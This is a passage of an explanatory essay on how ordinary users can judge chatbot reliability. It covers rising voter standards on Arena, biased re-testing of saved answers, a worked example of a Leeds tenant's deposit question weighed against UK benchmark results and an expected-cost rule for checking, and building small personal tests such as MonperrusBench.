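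Individual voters became harsher over time. Among the 24,508 who were active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived, with the share among first votes rising by 1.25 percentage points for each later month of arrival. They had presumably formed their expectations elsewhere, perhaps by using other chatbots. Voters did not become harsher right after a contest with an especially strong model, so the change looks gradual.

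Models improved greatly over the same period. A typical Arena model from August 2024 would have beaten one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all contests in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

Harder questions could also have caused more rejections. But the rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English questions with no follow-ups, and it continued between changes to the website. The data contain no text from the questions or answers, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu can't rule out that questions became harder in ways their labels missed. None of the labels marks questions about recent events. A fixed model without web search would do worse on these every month, so its answers would become less useful even though nobody had changed it.

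The study identifies voters by network address, which several people may share, and Arena's visitors are not typical chatbot users. The study also can't show whether standards have kept rising since August 2024.

The votes also don't show whether users have come to expect more or are reading more closely, and the difference matters for judging reliability. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and a user learns to notice 40% of its errors instead of 20%. The errors they notice will double, from 2 to 4 in every 100 answers. The chatbot will seem to be getting worse, but the user's new opinion of it will be more accurate.

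### What a user could check

The explanations predict different things, and someone who has kept old questions and answers can test some of them.

| Explanation | What we would expect | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The system changed | Answers to the same questions got worse after a certain date | Ask old questions again and read the release notes |
| Answers vary by chance | Good and bad answers to the same question on the same day | Ask several times, each time in a new chat |
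| The user expects more | Old answers now look as poor as new ones | Reread old answers without knowing their dates |

More than one explanation may be true. A user could compare old and new answers fairly by asking a friend to mix them up and remove the dates. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose a more careful version: researchers would show people stronger or weaker AI, then have everyone rate the same saved answers.

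The old questions that a user asks again need to be an ordinary sample. People tend to save impressive answers, and that alone can make a chatbot seem to decline. If a user saved only questions that the chatbot answered correctly, but it usually gets 70% of such questions right, it will get about 70% of the saved ones right when asked again. That looks like a fall from 100%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The questions should also have answers that the user can look up and that stay the same over time, unlike tax thresholds.

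With such a sample, the user can count how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. If the chatbot hasn't changed, each switch is equally likely to go either way. If five answers switched, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance that all five got worse, but three getting worse and two getting better would be unremarkable.

Even a clear decline in a chatbot's answers wouldn't show that the company had replaced the model. The answers may have changed because the app found different web pages or used information from earlier chats. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to stop one conversation from affecting the next, and an ordinary user can do the same.

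Release notes can confirm a change but can't rule one out. Complaints from other people are useful if they begin at about the same time and describe the same fault, such as stray characters in the replies. A general feeling that a chatbot has become "dumber" is much weaker evidence, because many people's expectations may be rising together.

The best test would be to ask the old and new versions the same questions on the same day, several times each. Developers can do this while the company still offers both, but people who use the app usually can't.

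## How can a lay user combine this evidence for one new question?

A tenant in Leeds has moved out of a flat and asks a general chatbot, with web search on, how long the landlord has to return the deposit. The tenant can't tell from the reply whether it is right, but can estimate how often such replies are wrong and weigh that against the effort of checking.

The correct answer is on GOV.UK, the British government's website. According to its page *Tenancy deposit protection*, the landlord must return the money within 10 days of the two sides agreeing how much the tenant will get back. If the tenant leaves on June 1 and they agree on June 20, the landlord has until June 30. A chatbot that replied "10 days after you move out" would be counting the right number of days from the wrong date.

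### Finding the nearest test

The tenant needs a test that is close to their own case in subject, place and use of tools. Housing Statute QA, which *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) introduced, is close in subject but covers American law. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses 6,853 yes/no questions from it, which reflect the law on January 1, 2021. These questions cover 226 legal provisions, and for 183 of the provisions the answer depends on the jurisdiction. A high score on this test is therefore very weak evidence that a chatbot will answer a tenant in Leeds correctly.

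Three British tests are more useful. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy across all topics for the government's own chatbot, which answers only from GOV.UK's guidance. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports how 11 models did on ODI's CitizenQuery-UK test without searching the web. In September 2025, Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights.

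| Test | How the chatbot answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | From GOV.UK pages | 90% of answers accurate |
| CitizenQuery-UK | From memory | Average scores of 0.75 to 0.87 |
| Which? | As an ordinary consumer tool | Overall marks of 55 to 71 out of 100 |

Only the first result is a share of correct answers. The Which? score combines marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. In CitizenQuery-UK, an AI grader splits each reply into claims and compares them with the facts in an expected answer. If the expected answer has four facts, and three of a reply's six claims each match a different fact, then half the claims are supported and the reply covers three quarters of the facts. The score is the harmonic mean of these two fractions, 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75), or 0.6. An average score of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean that 87% of replies were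 right.

GOV.UK Chat's 90% figure is the best starting point because it covers the right country, and a general chatbot with web search may well find the same GOV.UK page.

### From one figure to a range

The Government Digital Service reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in its second trial. If the 90% accuracy figure comes from those answers, the error rate is between about 8% and 12%, allowing only for chance. The differences between that test and the tenant's question matter much more than this margin.

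Some of them suggest a higher error rate. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. Its accuracy may also vary by topic. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes an outside test on a few tax questions, in which accuracy seemed to be below 90%. For example, the chatbot said that someone who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax, which may be false. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that the tools Which? tested often missed differences between UK regions, particularly on legal questions. The tenant can reduce that risk by mentioning England in the question.

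Other differences suggest a lower error rate. The Government Digital Service counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, and many of the "inaccurate" answers dealt with only part of a question. The deposit question is also short and has one main answer. In another test, Which? found that chatbots did better on simple questions whose answers were easy to find online.

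Nobody publishes an accuracy figure for deposit questions, so the tenant can't reweight the results by kind of question and has to use judgement. A reasonable allowance would be a factor of 2.5 either side of the original 10% error rate, or 4% to 25%.

The test is also out of date, because Government Digital Service published its figure in March 2026 and a new type of tenancy replaced the most common one in England on May 1. A chatbot could still be using old pages. In November, *AI tools provide inconsistent rental property advice* (Loc, 2026) reported that an estate agency had asked three chatbots what to look for in a rented flat, and only Claude mentioned that periodic tenancies had replaced fixed terms. One broad question is weak evidence about deposits, but it shows that chatbots can leave out the change.

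Chatbots may also have improved since March. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy had risen from 76% in its earliest test, and Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes years of changes to its search, instructions and models. Allowing for changes in both directions might widen the range to between 2% and 30%, though another careful person could choose somewhat different limits.

Personal experience should change this range only if the tenant checked the answers, not if they merely sounded right. If the tenant checked twenty answers about similar rules and all were correct, the exact form of the rule of three would lower the upper limit from 30% to about 14%, while the lower limit would stay at 2%.

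### When to check

Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the average loss if it is, and C the cost of checking. The tenant should check when:

p × L > C

The threshold is therefore an error rate of C/L. If the tenant values their time at £30 an hour and needs ten minutes to find and read the right page, C is £5.

GOV.UK says there may be a time limit for raising a dispute when a tenant can't contact the landlord, so a tenant who kept waiting because of a wrong answer might lose a £500 deposit. But if the tenant only wants to know roughly when to expect the money, a wrong answer might waste £5 worth of time on an unnecessary phone call.

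| Average loss from a wrong answer | Threshold for a £5 check | With an error rate of 2% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| £500 | 1% | Check |
| £50 | 10% | Depends on the error rate |
| £5 | 100% | Don't check |

In the first and last rows, better evidence about reliability wouldn't change the decision. With £500 at stake, an unchecked answer from even a chatbot that was right 98% of the time would lose £10 on average, twice the cost of checking.

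The middle row could apply if only one wrong answer in ten would cost the tenant the £500. The average loss from an unchecked answer would then be between £1 and £15, so evidence of reliability could change whether checking is worthwhile. If the tenant had checked 30 answers to similar questions and all were correct, the upper limit would fall to 9.5%, just under the threshold, and the tenant could skip the check. But checking 30 answers at £5 each would cost £150, so using this evidence only makes sense if the tenant had already checked them for other reasons.

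It is usually easier to make the check quicker. If the chatbot links to the GOV.UK page, reading the relevant sentence might take the tenant one minute, valued at 50p. For a £50 loss, the chance of error above which checking is worthwhile then falls from 10% to 1%, so the tenant should check after all.

This rule assumes that the check catches every error. If it catches only half, the threshold doubles, from 1% to 2% for a £500 loss. A second chatbot is a poor check, as the answers about Pennsylvania's mail ballots showed.

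### A small personal test

People can also test a chatbot on questions whose answers they already know. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus gave each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in its reply by hand.

He tested 33 models between April 2025 and February 2026. Thirteen made no errors and seven made at least seven each. GPT-5 made none, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none. Some models gave the year of his doctorate as 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, and others invented awards, errors that few other readers would have noticed.

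Monperrus reports only one reply per model, so GPT-5.1's two errors don't show that it was less reliable than GPT-5. Longer replies also have more room for mistakes. The shortest reply had no errors, while the longest, eight times as long, had at least ten. Another model replied that there was no widely recognised person of that name, which avoided false statements about his life but was no use as a biography.

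His report also prints many of the correct facts, but a personal test works better if it stays private.

Someone who wants to build one could do the following:

1. Write down 20 questions and their answers before asking any of them, and decide what will count as correct.
2. Ask each question in a new chat, with memory of earlier chats switched off.
3. Save the replies with the date, the model name on the screen and the settings.
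4. Ask the same questions again after an update or a few months later, once you have made sure that the answers are still correct.

Choosing the questions first avoids a biased selection. Old conversations are a good source of realistic questions. For example, Nicholas Carlini took a set of nearly 100 tests from his own conversations with language models (ezyang, 2025).

Twenty questions are too few to measure a low error rate precisely. If the chatbot gets 18 right, its true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%, which is no narrower than the tenant's range of 2% to 30%. But a chatbot that gets nine wrong is clearly unreliable on those questions.

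The questions people know best may also be unusually easy for a chatbot. *Introducing and Deprecating WoFBench* (jefftk, 2026) is a joking account of a test of knowledge of the *Wings of Fire* books, which AI models answered almost perfectly from the start. Popular books are widely discussed online, while a local housing rule may appear on only a few pages. Experts also know which details to include in a question. A plumber asking about a boiler will probably give the model number and fault code, but when asking about a tenancy may not think to say which part of the UK it is in.

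To test the chatbot on an unfamiliar subject, the tenant could write questions in everyday language based on official pages. GOV.UK's deposit page, for example, says that landlords have 30 days to put a deposit in a protection scheme and don't have to protect a holding deposit, which a person pays to reserve a property. These questions are closer to the real one than questions about a favourite book, but they still tend to cover facts that are easy to find. They should come from several different pages.

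### Choosing a chatbot and trusting an answer

Someone who is going to use a chatbot anyway has to pick one, so even weak evidence from a ranking can help. Rankings help much less with deciding whether to check an answer, because they don't give an error rate to compare with the threshold.

The best choice can depend on the subject. Google offers both a chatbot, Gemini, and AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Laughlin reports that AI Overviews did better than Gemini on legal and health questions, but worse on money and consumer rights. The test had only 40 questions across all these subjects, and an overview appeared for 28 of them. This is a reason to try AI Overviews first for a legal question, but not to trust them without checking.

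The choice can also depend on how much a user minds an occasional very bad answer. In the basic version of CitizenQuery-UK, GPT-5.2's typical answer was better than Claude 4.5 Haiku's (a median score of 0.96 against 0.92), but its average was lower (0.81 against 0.87) because its worst answers pulled it down. Majithia and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on only 500 questions, and both models are now old, but the example shows why someone who rarely checks answers might prefer a chatbot with a lower median and a higher average.

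A personal test of 20 questions can also help a user choose between two chatbots if one is much more accurate. If one is right 95% of the time and the other 85%, and their mistakes are independent, the better one will score higher about 79% of the time, tie about 13% of the time and score lower about 8% of the time.

When £500 is at stake, relying on an unchecked answer would cost the tenant an average of £75 with the worse chatbot and £25 with the better one. Both amounts are well above the £5 cost of checking.
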